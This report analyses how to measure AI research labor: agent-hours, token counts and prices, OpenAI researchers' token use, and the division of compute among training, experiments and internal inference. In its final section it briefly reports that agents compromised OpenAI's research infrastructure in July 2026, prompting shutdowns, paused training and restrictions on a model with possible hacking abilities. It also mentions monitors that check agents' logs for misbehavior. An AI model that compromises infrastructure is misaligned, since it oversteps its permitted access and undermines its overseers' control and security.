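The number of agents running at once also depends on how many requests a company chooses to process together on each chip. Larger groups let the chip produce more tokens in total, because it reads the model's parameters from memory once for the whole group, but each copy runs more slowly. With the same chips, a company can therefore run many slow copies or fewer fast ones.

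A group of chips might be able to run either 100 copies at 20 tokens a second each or 25 copies at 60 tokens a second each. The slow setting produces 2,000 tokens a second in total and the fast one 1,500. If the earlier 100-hour job consists entirely of generating text at 20 tokens a second, it takes 7.2 million tokens.

| | 100 slow copies | 25 fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential tenth | 10 hours | 3.3 hours |
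| Remaining work | 0.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Time to finish | 10.9 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Agent-hours of actual work | 100 | 33 |

The fast copies finish in less than half the time, even though together they produce a quarter fewer tokens per second. At these speeds, they finish first whenever more than about half a percent of the job is sequential. If the whole job can be divided, the slow copies finish first, taking an hour compared with an hour and 20 minutes for the fast copies.

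The economists' exponent $\lambda$ gives a similar answer. Running every copy twice as fast doubles the rate of work, while doubling the number of copies multiplies it by only $2^\lambda$. With the speeds in the example, the fast setting has the higher rate of work if $\lambda$ is below about 0.79. At 0.7, its rate is about 14 percent higher.

So a company that uses its chips well may report fewer agents and fewer agent-hours than one that uses them badly. Speed helps less when agents are waiting for a training run, which is the longest sequential step in much AI research. In that case, it makes sense to run more copies at low cost and let them wait.

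### Experiments with teams of agents

Early experiments often compared a team of agents with a single agent without giving both the same resources. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Hadfield, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic in which a lead agent sends subagents to search for information in parallel. The system beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's internal test of research questions. But teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, and some of the gain probably came from the extra tokens rather than the division of labor.

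*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by giving teams and single agents the same token budgets across 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. The results depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 80.9 percent better than one agent. On a planning task where each step changes the options for the next, every type of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Agents working without contact also multiplied errors much more than teams whose coordinator could catch some of them.

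Kim and colleagues also found that the total number of steps rose roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a team more than tripled the steps. With a fixed computing budget, teams larger than three or four left each agent too little computation for reasoning. A fifth agent may still be useful to a company that buys more chips, because the company can give each new agent its own budget, whereas the experiment divided a fixed amount of computing among more agents.

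In April 2026 Anthropic tested a team of AI agents on a research problem in AI safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings through a common forum. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97 percent of the performance gap they were asked to close. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week.

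If the two people worked five eight-hour days each, they put in 10 workdays in total, compared with the agents' 100. The agents closed about four times as much of the gap with ten times as many hours. This comparison is rough, because nobody can close more than 100 percent of the gap and the last part may be the hardest. The experiment also had only one team size. Three agents running for the same length of time might have closed 90 percent of the gap or 40, and estimating $\lambda$ for agents would require knowing which.

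## Tokens and what they cost at list prices

Token counts, unlike agent-hours and concurrency, don't depend on how fast a company's chips run its models. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens to finish a task writes the same number whether that takes ten minutes or an hour, and an agent waiting overnight for a training job adds none. But some kinds of token take much more computation than others, and the most common kind takes the least.

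### Fresh input, cached input and output

*Fresh input* is text the model processes for the first time, such as a request, a code file or an error message. The system stores the results of this processing. At the next step the model uses the whole record of the session again, but the system can load the stored results for the part already processed, which is called *cached input*.

*Output* is what the model writes, one token after another. Besides commands and messages, it includes the *reasoning* that a model writes before it acts. Developers often show customers only a summary of this reasoning, or none of it, but charge for all of it as output. A one-line reply can therefore be billed as several thousand output tokens.

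In early September, a million tokens on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 as fresh input, $0.40 as cached input and $20 as output, according to eesel AI's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* (2026), which copies its figures from OpenAI's price page. Fresh input that the system stores for reuse, called a cache write, cost $5 per million tokens. The larger GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much in every category.

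### A session of 50 steps

Suppose an agent works through a task in 50 steps (developers often call them turns). The record starts at 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and grows by 2,000 tokens a step. Half of the growth is the agent's own output, and the other half is what the computer returns. The model reads 20,000 tokens at the first step, 22,000 at the second and 118,000 at the fiftieth, for a total of

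$$50 \times 20{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times \frac{49 \times 50}{2} = 3{,}450{,}000$$

The session produces only 50,000 output tokens. At invented prices of $5 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, it costs about $3.50.

| | Tokens | Share of tokens | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 118,000 | 3.4% | $0.59 | 17% |
| Cached input | 3,332,000 | 95.2% | $1.67 | 48% |
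| Output | 50,000 | 1.4% | $1.25 | 36% |
| Total | 3,500,000 | 100% | $3.51 | 100% |

Fresh input equals the length of the record at the last step, because the model processes each piece of the record fresh exactly once. Without caching, all 3.45 million input tokens would be fresh, and the session would cost $18.50.

The raw total, 3.5 million tokens, is about as much text as thirty novels. The session contains only about 119,000 tokens if each is counted once, but the agent reread most of them dozens of times. The total also grows faster than the work. In a session twice as long, with 100 steps, the agent would read 11.9 million tokens, 3.4 times as many, to write twice as much. If it stopped halfway through the original session and continued from a 20,000-token summary, it would read 2.2 million tokens instead of 3.45 million. A company that got better at writing such summaries, or at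 splitting long tasks among subagents, would report fewer tokens for the same research.

Counting only output tokens leaves out the rereading, but it also misses work that consists mainly of reading. An agent that reads 200 transcripts of a model's behavior and marks each one "fine" or "suspicious" produces almost no output.

### Prices as a way to add unlike tokens

Multiplying each kind of token by its price puts them all on one scale:

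$$V = p_f T_f + p_c T_c + p_o T_o$$

Here $T_f$, $T_c$ and $T_o$ are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, the $p$'s are their prices, and $V$ is the total value in dollars. Economists also use prices to add apples and steel when they calculate a country's output. In the invented session, one output token counts as much as five fresh input tokens or 50 cached ones, so the whole session is worth about 140,000 output tokens. These weights make sense if prices roughly follow the computing power that each kind of token needs.

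Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, used 603 billion tokens in 30 days on an open-source project called OpenClaw, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. About 100 instances of Codex made 7.6 million requests, and OpenAI covered the $1.3 million cost. Each request averaged about 79,000 tokens, and the average price was $2.16 per million tokens. That price is far below what GPT-5.6 Sol charges for output and about half what it charges for fresh input, so most of the tokens were probably cached input.

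### What list prices distort

Dollar figures at list prices are easy to understand but look like spending. The figure of more than $600 a day for OpenAI's median researcher is what an outside customer would have paid for the same tokens, and OpenAI does not pay its own list price. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described the median researcher as burning that amount "in computing costs", and ITPro wrote that the company's researchers spend about that much on AI tools. Mink, who covered the September post for The Rundown AI, noted that OpenAI doesn't disclose what the tokens cost it.

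The gap between price and cost can also change when the research doesn't. At the end of June, The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reported a saving large enough to double the gap between a dollar of list price and what OpenAI pays to serve it. List prices are still a fair measure of what OpenAI gives up when chips are scarce, because each token a researcher uses is one the company can't sell at list price, or near it after discounts. The company gives up much less at night, when customers are asleep and chips are idle.

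When AI research labor is measured at list prices, price cuts make it look smaller. The trade publication CMOtech reported that OpenAI lowered the prices of its GPT-5.6 models during 2026. If a developer halves all its prices, the hypothetical session drops from $3.50 to $1.75, and a researcher who runs twice as many sessions appears to use no more AI. Statisticians who track economic growth avoid this problem by valuing every year's goods at the prices of a single year. A developer could do the same with tokens, as long as its researchers kept using the same models.

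New models also distort the figure, in the opposite direction. At the September prices, with all new text charged as cache writes, the 50-step session costs $2.92 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $7.31 on GPT-6 Astra. A researcher who switched from Sol to Astra and changed nothing else would appear to use two and a half times as much AI. Some of that increase may be real, since a stronger model should get more done with each token, but the price may not rise in proportion to the work.

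Better models can also need fewer tokens. The Next Web reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a coding benchmark while writing 54 percent fewer output tokens. On those tasks, a company using Fable 5 would record more than twice as many output tokens for slightly worse results. Changes to the software around a model can have an even larger effect. According to CMOtech, OpenAI raised Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens, by managing the record better and keeping the model's earlier reasoning available. Measured by output tokens alone, the improved agent would appear to do a sixth as much work.

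Finally, researchers at a leading developer often use unreleased models, which have no list price. OpenAI's chart of daily use by its median researcher jumps in late July, and the programmer Willison (2026) guessed that researchers had gained access to Astra before its release. OpenAI does not explain how it valued tokens from unreleased models. It could have used the price of the closest public model or the price it planned to charge for Astra. For a researcher who used only Astra, $600 of use a day at Astra's September prices would be $240 at Sol's.

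### How much OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI has published two series on its researchers' token use, one in output tokens and one in dollars. The output series is simpler because prices and rereading don't affect it. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, counting both Codex and ChatGPT. OpenAI's summary of the study puts the increase at 56 times, compared with 32 in customer support, 27 in engineering and 13 in the legal department.

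A 56-fold increase in seven months is a doubling about every five weeks. It partly reflects a low starting point, since most staff still used chatbots more than agents in November 2025. Longer reasoning would also raise output, even if researchers delegated no more work. The gap between departments is still informative because all of them had access to the company's tools over the same months. Research grew twice as fast as engineering, although coding agents suit engineering just as well.

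The dollar series covers 2026.

| | Median researcher, per day | Heavy users, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | |
| Mid-August | More than $600 | More than $7,000 (90th percentile) |
| October | $2,400 | Up to $23,000 |

The March figure comes from Tunguz (2026), an investor who compared it with the August figure and found a fortyfold increase in under five months. OpenAI gave the August figures in its September post and the October median in its November post. Udinmwen reports the $23,000 figure and describes it as the daily use of "top researchers", which may or may not mean the 90th percentile. If it does, the 90th percentile more than tripled in about two months while the median quadrupled.

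From late March to mid-August the median doubled about every 26 days, and from mid-August to October it doubled roughly once a month. If Willison's guess is right and OpenAI valued Astra at its later list price, some of the earlier growth came only from a higher price. A complete switch from Sol to Astra would account for about 1.3 of the 5.4 doublings between March and August, and the remaining 4.1 would have taken 35 days each. Token use would then have grown quickly but fairly steadily, without a burst in the summer.

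### Epoch AI's estimate of monthly doubling

Epoch AI arrived at a similar rate by fitting a curve to OpenAI's published data. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimated the growth from what the page calls "breakpoint fits". A breakpoint fit assumes that growth ran at one steady rate until some date and at a different steady rate afterwards. With $v(t)$ as the value of daily use at time $t$ in months, a simple version is

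$$\log_2 v(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - \tau)$$

The logarithm turns steady doubling into a straight line. The line has slope $b$ before the breakpoint $\tau$ and slope $b + c$ after it, and a computer tries different values of $\tau$ to find the bent line that best fits the data. After the breakpoint, use doubles every $1/(b+c)$ months. For example, if $b$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.7, use doubles every 3.3 months before the breakpoint and every month after it.

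This method is better than a single line when growth has sped up, because a single line would average the slow early months with the fast recent ones. But the recent slope rests on only a few months of data, so a sudden jump within those months makes it steeper. A jump caused by a new model's higher price would look like faster growth in use. The choice of start date can also move the breakpoint.

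Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* dates the estimate to October 5 and credits it to Yafah Edelman as well as Luke Emberson. The October median, which OpenAI published six weeks later, is a good test of the estimate and fits it, since $600 doubled twice is $2,400. Epoch AI's list has "spending" instead of "use" in the estimate's title, but "use" is the better word because no researcher pays the bill.

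Monthly doubling can't last long. After another year, the median researcher would use nearly $10 million of tokens a day. Token prices, chip supply or a lack of useful tasks would stop the growth well before then.

### Median dollars and average hours

In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used $600 of tokens a day, and its research organization ran 24.8 agent-hours for each day of human work. These figures don't give a reliable cost per agent-hour, because one is for the median researcher and the other is for the whole organization. Dividing them gives about $24, which looks reasonable next to two other cases. Anthropic's April experiment with nine agents used about $18,000 of computing over 800 agent-hours, or $22.50 an hour. Steinberger's 100 instances cost about $18 an hour each if they ran without a break for 30 days.

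Those two divisions are sound because the dollars and hours in each belong to the same agents. OpenAI's figures do not match in this way, because the $600 is for one person in the middle of the range, while the 24.8 hours is an average that the heaviest users pull up.

Suppose a research organization has three members. They use $100, $600 and $8,300 of tokens a day, and their agents run for 2, 10 and 62 hours.

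| | Dollars | Agent-hours | Dollars per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Median user | 600 | 10 | 60 |
| Heavy user | 8,300 | 62 | 134 |
| Whole organization | 9,000 | 74 | 122 |

The median is $600 and the average running time is 24.7 hours, both almost exactly the same as at OpenAI. Dividing the median by the average running time again gives $24 an hour, but every agent in the organization costs more than that, and the average agent-hour costs five times as much.

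OpenAI's two August percentiles set a minimum for the average. At least a tenth of researchers used $7,000 or more, and another four-tenths used $600 or more. Even if everyone else used nothing, the average would be at least

$$0.1 \times 7{,}000 + 0.4 \times 600 = 940$$

dollars a day, which is $38 per agent-hour if the two measures cover the same agents. The true average is probably a good deal higher. Incomes and other quantities with a few very large values often follow a *lognormal* curve, whose mean is

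$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln(P_{90}/\text{median})}{1.28}$$

where $P_{90}$ is the 90th percentile. Such a curve through OpenAI's two points has a mean of about $3,800 a day, or roughly $150 per agent-hour. The figure depends heavily on the top few percent of users, about whom the two percentiles contain no information, so it is a guess at the scale and no more. The minimum is enough to rule out $24.

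### Tokens compared with salaries

A company that knows its total token use can compare the cost of those tokens with what it pays its people. OpenAI's November post does this by measuring agent usage relative to human labor costs. The comparison is attractive because both sides are in dollars and it can be made without judging how many people an agent is worth.

Suppose a researcher costs a company $1 million a year in salary, stock and benefits, or $4,000 for each of 250 working days. OpenAI's median use would then have been 15 percent of the cost of a researcher in August and 60 percent in October. The average is the right figure for the organization as a whole, but it is much less certain.

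| | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median use | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Lowest possible average use | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Average use on a lognormal curve | 0.9 | 2.8 |

These are ratios of token value to the invented labor cost, and the October averages assume that $23,000 is the 90th percentile. So by October, OpenAI's researchers could have been using tokens worth somewhat less than the company spent to employ them, or nearly three times that amount.

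The ratio also depends on the number of days counted per year. Tunguz multiplied the 90th percentile's $7,000 a day by 365 to get about $2.5 million. Using 250 working days gives $1.75 million. Agents can run at weekends, but researchers start fewer of them then, so multiplying a working-day figure by 365 would overstate the yearly total.

Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in stock, so if a company's valuation doubles, the cost of employing the same people can rise sharply. The ratio of token cost to labor cost then falls, even though nobody has changed how they work. A cut in token prices also lowers the ratio. Comparisons over several months would be safer with pay and token prices both fixed at one date.

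A ratio of one means that the company could have sold the tokens its researchers used for as much as it pays the researchers. It does not mean that agents do half of the research. ITPro's article also cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher was already far past that point in October, with use worth $600,000 over 250 working days. That figure does not measure how much work the tokens did compared with a developer.

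### Sorting tokens by research activity

Total use doesn't show what researchers use agents for, so OpenAI sorted their coding-agent tokens into the six phases of work described earlier. The phases come from a classification published by Epoch AI, which took the idea from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and adapted it to the development of leading AI models. Here are the phases, applied to the learning-rate test from the beginning of this report.

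| Phase | What it covers | In the learning-rate test |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | The researcher chooses to test the schedule |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | The plan for two matched runs |
| Build | Code and datasets | The new schedule and its tests |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Starting, watching and restarting the runs |
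| Analyze | Experiments, models, outside work | Comparing the two results |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status | The half-page report |

One session can include all six activities, so assigning tokens to activities is harder than counting them. Suppose the agent writes 50,000 tokens during the test, with 30,000 on code, 8,000 on the runs, 10,000 on analysis and 2,000 on the report. Code gets 60 percent of the tokens if the analyst labels each step separately, but all of them if the analyst labels the whole session by its main activity. OpenAI doesn't describe how it assigned tokens to activities, though it did use an AI agent as a classifier when it measured how often research tasks succeeded.

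Other evidence from inside OpenAI supports the sorting's finding that technical help increased between January and August 2026. Several teams held office hours where colleagues could bring broken experiments, and attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved to another channel staffed by people. A drop in questions to humans is more convincing evidence that agents are replacing human help than a rise in tokens, which could come from agents giving longer answers.

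Monitoring a training run takes few output tokens, but it could be the largest activity of the day when measured in agent-hours. An agent that checks a six-hour run every 20 minutes does so 18 times. If it writes 100 tokens at each check, it writes 1,800 in all, less than 4 percent of what the coding session above produced. If it also rereads a 50,000-token record each time, it reads 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them cached.

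High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of output tokens, probably in part because people still do it. OpenAI states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But planning also takes few words, so its share would be small even if agents did a good deal of it. A decision to drop a line of research can take one sentence and save a month of work, while the code for a single experiment runs to thousands of tokens.

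A small share can also hide fast growth. If total output grows fortyfold and planning stays at 1 percent of it, agents write 40 times as many planning tokens as before. A better test would count decisions instead of tokens, recording whether a person or an agent chose to run each new experiment. In the learning-rate test, an agent might need 1,000 tokens to propose the schedule itself. Its output would rise by only 2 percent, but it would take over the one decision that the researcher made at the start.

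## Inference compute divided by purpose

Every token an agent reads or writes uses chip time that could have gone to training a model or serving customers. A developer that records how it divides its chips among these purposes can work out how much of its computing goes to AI research labor without relying on list prices.

Chan and colleagues divide a developer's computing into seven uses.

| Use | What the chips do |
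|---|---|
| Pre-training | Teach a new model to predict a very large body of text |
| Mid-training | Continue that training on smaller, more carefully chosen material |
| Post-training | Turn the result into a useful assistant or agent |
| Evaluation | Test what a model can do and how it behaves |
| Experiments | Try out ideas, usually on models smaller than the final one |
| Internal inference | Run models for the company's own staff and agents |
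| Service to customers | Run models for the public and other businesses |

Internal inference is the category closest to AI research labor, but public estimates usually don't show it separately because they divide compute only into research and development (R&D) and inference.

### Assigning a job to a purpose

When a researcher starts a training run, scheduling software records who submitted it, the project, the number of chips, and the start and stop times. A program called a classifier can then use this record to label the job, for example as an experiment or an evaluation. Chan and colleagues consider this fairly feasible because companies already track their computing closely to control costs, and they plan pre-training months ahead on reserved hardware.

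Inference is harder to assign because one chip can process a customer's question and a researcher's agent at the same time. The company has to split the chip's time by each user's share of tokens, weighted by the computing each kind of token needs. Suppose 1,000 chips run models for a day, for a total of 24,000 chip-hours. If staff account for 30 percent of the weighted tokens, internal inference is 7,200 chip-hours. A second classifier can use agent and chat logs to separate research from other staff work, such as drafting contracts. If 80 percent of staff use is research, research inference is 5,760 chip-hours.

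This method also assigns staff a share of the chips' idle time, even if they run agents only at night, when using spare chips costs the company little. That is reasonable for measuring labor, because an agent does the same work at night as during the day.

Each purpose's share of compute also depends on the unit. Chan and colleagues define their measure in arithmetic operations, while financial accounts are in dollars and schedulers record chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pre-training and a lower percentage in work that is mostly inference. If a company uses 100 chip-hours for training at 30 percent of peak speed and 100 for inference at 10 percent, inference is half of the chip-hours but a quarter of the operations.

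### Jobs that fit two categories

In *reinforcement learning*, a form of post-training, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the model toward the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, since the model runs much as it would for a customer. If 80 of a job's 100 chips run the model and 20 adjust it, the job is 80 percent inference by type of computation but entirely post-training by purpose. Purpose is the better guide for counting labor because the attempts are practice, and nobody uses the code they produce.

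Developers also run models to write training data. Some of this is close to reinforcement learning, as when a script sends a million similar requests and passes the answers to the next training run. But people used to write much of this data, and an agent that designs a new practice environment is doing an engineer's job. A company could reasonably count the planning agent's compute as internal inference and list bulk generation separately. Whatever rule a company picks, changing it between reports would create a false trend in the figures.

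Automated evaluations can look like research in activity logs. A test with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each starts 5,000 agent sessions. If each session lasts half an hour, the test adds 2,500 agent-hours, during which agents open files, write code and run commands as research agents do. A classifier based only on the logs might count all of those hours as research labor. Without data on who started each session and why, heavy testing before a product launch would look like a jump in research.

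Monitoring raises a similar difficulty. Some models check the logs of other agents for errors or misbehavior, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring coverage in the summer of 2026. If agents use 5,000 chips and a company adds monitors that use another 1,000, its internal inference rises by 20 percent while its agents do the same research as before. The monitors do work that people would otherwise have to do or skip, but that work is oversight and should be counted separately.

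Staff who use the public product create the opposite error. When a researcher asks ChatGPT a question, the request may go to the same servers as a customer's, and a company that sorts by server will record it as service to customers. Sorting by account fixes this. Johnston and colleagues counted OpenAI employees' use of both Codex and ChatGPT, so OpenAI can evidently identify its own staff.

### The agent's thinking and its experiments

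In the learning-rate test, the agent used a few minutes of chip time, while the two training runs it started used 16 chip-hours. An analyst measuring how much computing AI researchers use has to decide whether to count those runs toward the agent's total.

Take an invented developer with 100,000 chips.

| Use | Chips | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and mid-training | 10,000 | |
| Post-training | 20,000 | 12,000 run models to produce attempts |
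| Evaluation and monitoring | 5,000 | All of them run models |
| Experiments | 25,000 | Agents started the jobs on 15,000 |
| Internal inference | 5,000 | |
| Service to customers | 35,000 | |

The internal share could be any of the following.

| What the analyst counts | Chips | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own thinking | 5,000 | 5% |
| Thinking, evaluation and monitoring | 10,000 | 10% |
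| Thinking and the experiments that agents started | 20,000 | 20% |
| Every model running for an internal purpose | 22,000 | 22% |

The last two definitions give almost the same percentage but mostly count different chips, so two companies could report 20 and 22 percent while using their inference compute very differently.

Suppose that a year later agents start all the experiments, still on 25,000 chips. The share that includes experiments rises from 20 to 30 percent, even if the agents think no more than before. The increase reflects a change in who launches the work, but the scheduler records a run the same way whether the agent designed it or a person specified every setting. The narrow figure of 5 percent is a cleaner measure of labor, and the company can report experiments started by agents beside it.

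AI could do most of the research even if the narrow share is low. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that a leading company would spend only 5 to 10 percent of its compute on running AI researchers after AI had largely automated its research. It would spend 35 percent on their experiments and 20 percent on synthetic training data.

### Two measures of automation

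Chan and colleagues propose two measures that use this division. One is the distribution of compute usage across the seven categories. A shift toward internal inference would suggest that AI is doing more of the research, especially if internal inference grows faster than the compute used to serve customers. This comparison helps separate automation from ordinary growth. If the invented developer doubles all its computing, internal inference goes from 5,000 chips to 10,000, but it remains one seventh of the amount customers use.

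The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to research. If customer demand falls by a fifth, serving customers takes only 28,000 chips and the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.18. More efficient software can lower the internal share of all computing. If every model needs half as many chips for the same tokens, the invented developer can run its agents on 2,500 chips, and a naive reader would conclude from the lower share that research had become less automated.

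The other measure is the *capital share* of AI R&D spending, the percentage of a company's research budget that goes to computing:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{C}{C + W + O} \times 100$$

Here $C$ is the cost of computing for R&D, $W$ is the cost of research staff and $O$ is all other R&D spending. If agents take over work that people used to do, spending on computing should rise relative to spending on staff. Chan and colleagues think this is easy to calculate, since companies already keep R&D accounts for budgets and taxes.

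Its weakness is that very different events change it by similar amounts. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research computing, $3 billion on staff and $1 billion on everything else.

| What happens next | Computing | Staff | Other | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.0bn | $3.0bn | $1.0bn | 60% |
| Agents replace a third of staff | $6.5bn | $2.0bn | $1.0bn | 68% |
| Chip rental prices rise by 30% | $7.8bn | $3.0bn | $1.0bn | 66% |
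| The company buys a larger training run | $9.0bn | $3.0bn | $1.0bn | 69% |
| Staff pay rises by half | $6.0bn | $4.5bn | $1.0bn | 52% |

The price increase is realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that hourly chip prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Chan and colleagues also mention wasteful use of computing as a possible cause, and they propose reading the two measures together. In the table, replacing staff would raise internal inference, the larger run would raise pre-training, and a price increase would leave the distribution of chips unchanged. The two measures together can therefore distinguish three events that the capital share alone can't.

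Even a capital share near 100 percent wouldn't mean that AI research could continue without people, because people still make the chips and run the power plants. Chan and colleagues mention a broader version of the measure that includes human labor throughout the supply chain.

### How OpenAI and others divide their computing

The best public information is about OpenAI, and most of it comes from press reports on the company's finances. For 2024, Epoch AI started from figures that OpenAI had shown investors that September, which included a projection for the last quarter: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing, with the last item spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research computing in 2024 and spent $5 billion on R&D including training, about 74 percent of its computing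 budget. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, R&D would be $6 billion, or 77 percent. With no spreading, the share would be 69 percent.

By 2025 the split between R&D and serving customers had moved toward customers. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's inference spending in two ways. Press reports put it at over $8 billion, including about $4.5 billion for paying users, which leaves roughly $4 billion for free ChatGPT users. A reported profit margin of 33 percent on revenue of $13.1 billion implies $8.8 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing that year, so the higher figure leaves about $7 billion for R&D. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also describes the 2025 split as roughly even.

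For Anthropic, Epoch AI used projections that The Information reported in December 2025.

| Company and year | R&D computing | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $7bn | $8.8bn | About 45% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |

R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell even though its spending on R&D compute grew by about 40 percent, because compute for ChatGPT's users grew faster.

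These splits leave out the computing that cloud companies use to sell the same models. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models in its own products. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI estimated that including this computing would raise OpenAI's total by about 25 percent, or 50 percent at most. The 2025 R&D share would then fall from 45 percent to about 36 percent, or to 30 percent at the upper limit.

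For Google and Meta, even the total is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.6 million H100 chips in December 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google also uses its chips to serve cloud customers and to select the videos and advertisements people see, and outsiders don't know how it divides them, or how Meta divides its own. OpenAI's total, 1.7 million, is more certain because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it rents. No comparable data support a split by purpose at DeepMind or Meta.

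Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public gives a newer figure for computing costs but does not divide it by purpose. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that computing cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Sacra, an investment research site, puts the cost at $9.9 billion in the third quarter and the ratio of revenue to computing costs at 1.72, down from 2.08. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to expensive short-term computing, but the ratio would also have fallen if its researchers had used far more computing, because the expense covers more than serving customers.

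### What the R&D half contains

Most R&D computing does not go to the training runs that produce released models. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI estimated the cost of each such run. It assumed that GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Combining the lowest values gives $130 million and combining the highest gives $1.2 billion, so the estimate is loose. For other models, Epoch AI worked from the number of operations. Denain and Wu give the conversion as

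$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

where peak speed is in operations per second and utilization is the fraction of it that the chip reaches. A run of 10²⁵ operations on the chips they assume would cost about $22 million at 25 percent utilization and $2 an hour. Within their ranges for utilization and price, it could cost anything from $12 million to $56 million.

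Denain and Wu applied the method to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Across that range, final runs would account for less than half of the spending at all three companies.

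So about nine tenths of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to a mix of experiments, data generation and internal inference. Outsiders cannot separate these using dollar totals, but OpenAI's data on token use allow a rough guess about internal inference in 2026. If the 90th percentile of use among its researchers in October was $23,000 a day, the average was at least about $3,300 a day, and about $11,400 on the lognormal curve from the previous section. If we assume 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year, the total is between $0.8 billion and $2.9 billion a year. Internal inference for research would then be 2 to 6 percent of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

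That range uses list prices, which are probably well above OpenAI's costs, and the number of researchers is a guess. With 2,000 researchers the percentages double. But the result is close to the 5 to 10 percent in the AI 2027 forecast, and it makes a share of 30 or 40 percent look very unlikely.

OpenAI's capital share can also be estimated roughly. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* reports R&D spending of about $19 billion in 2025, using figures the journalist Ed Zitron published and the *Financial Times* confirmed. With $7 billion of R&D computing, the capital share is about 38 percent. Sevilla and colleagues elsewhere assume that inference took only 40 percent of OpenAI's computing, which would leave $9.6 billion for R&D and make the share 51 percent. An error of that size could hide several years of gradual automation.

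### The August 2026 reallocation

OpenAI's September post includes an unusual record of chips moving from one category to another. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service its training depended on and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that the largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller training, evaluations and other research continued.

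On August 7, early evidence that the Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to restrict it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline.

Those percentages are enough to work out how large the two groups were. If $A$ is the Astra-class allocation before the change and $B$ the allocation to all other models, then

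$$0.172\,B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A$$

so $B$ was about 2.9 times $A$. For every 100 chips in use before the restriction, the numbers are as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

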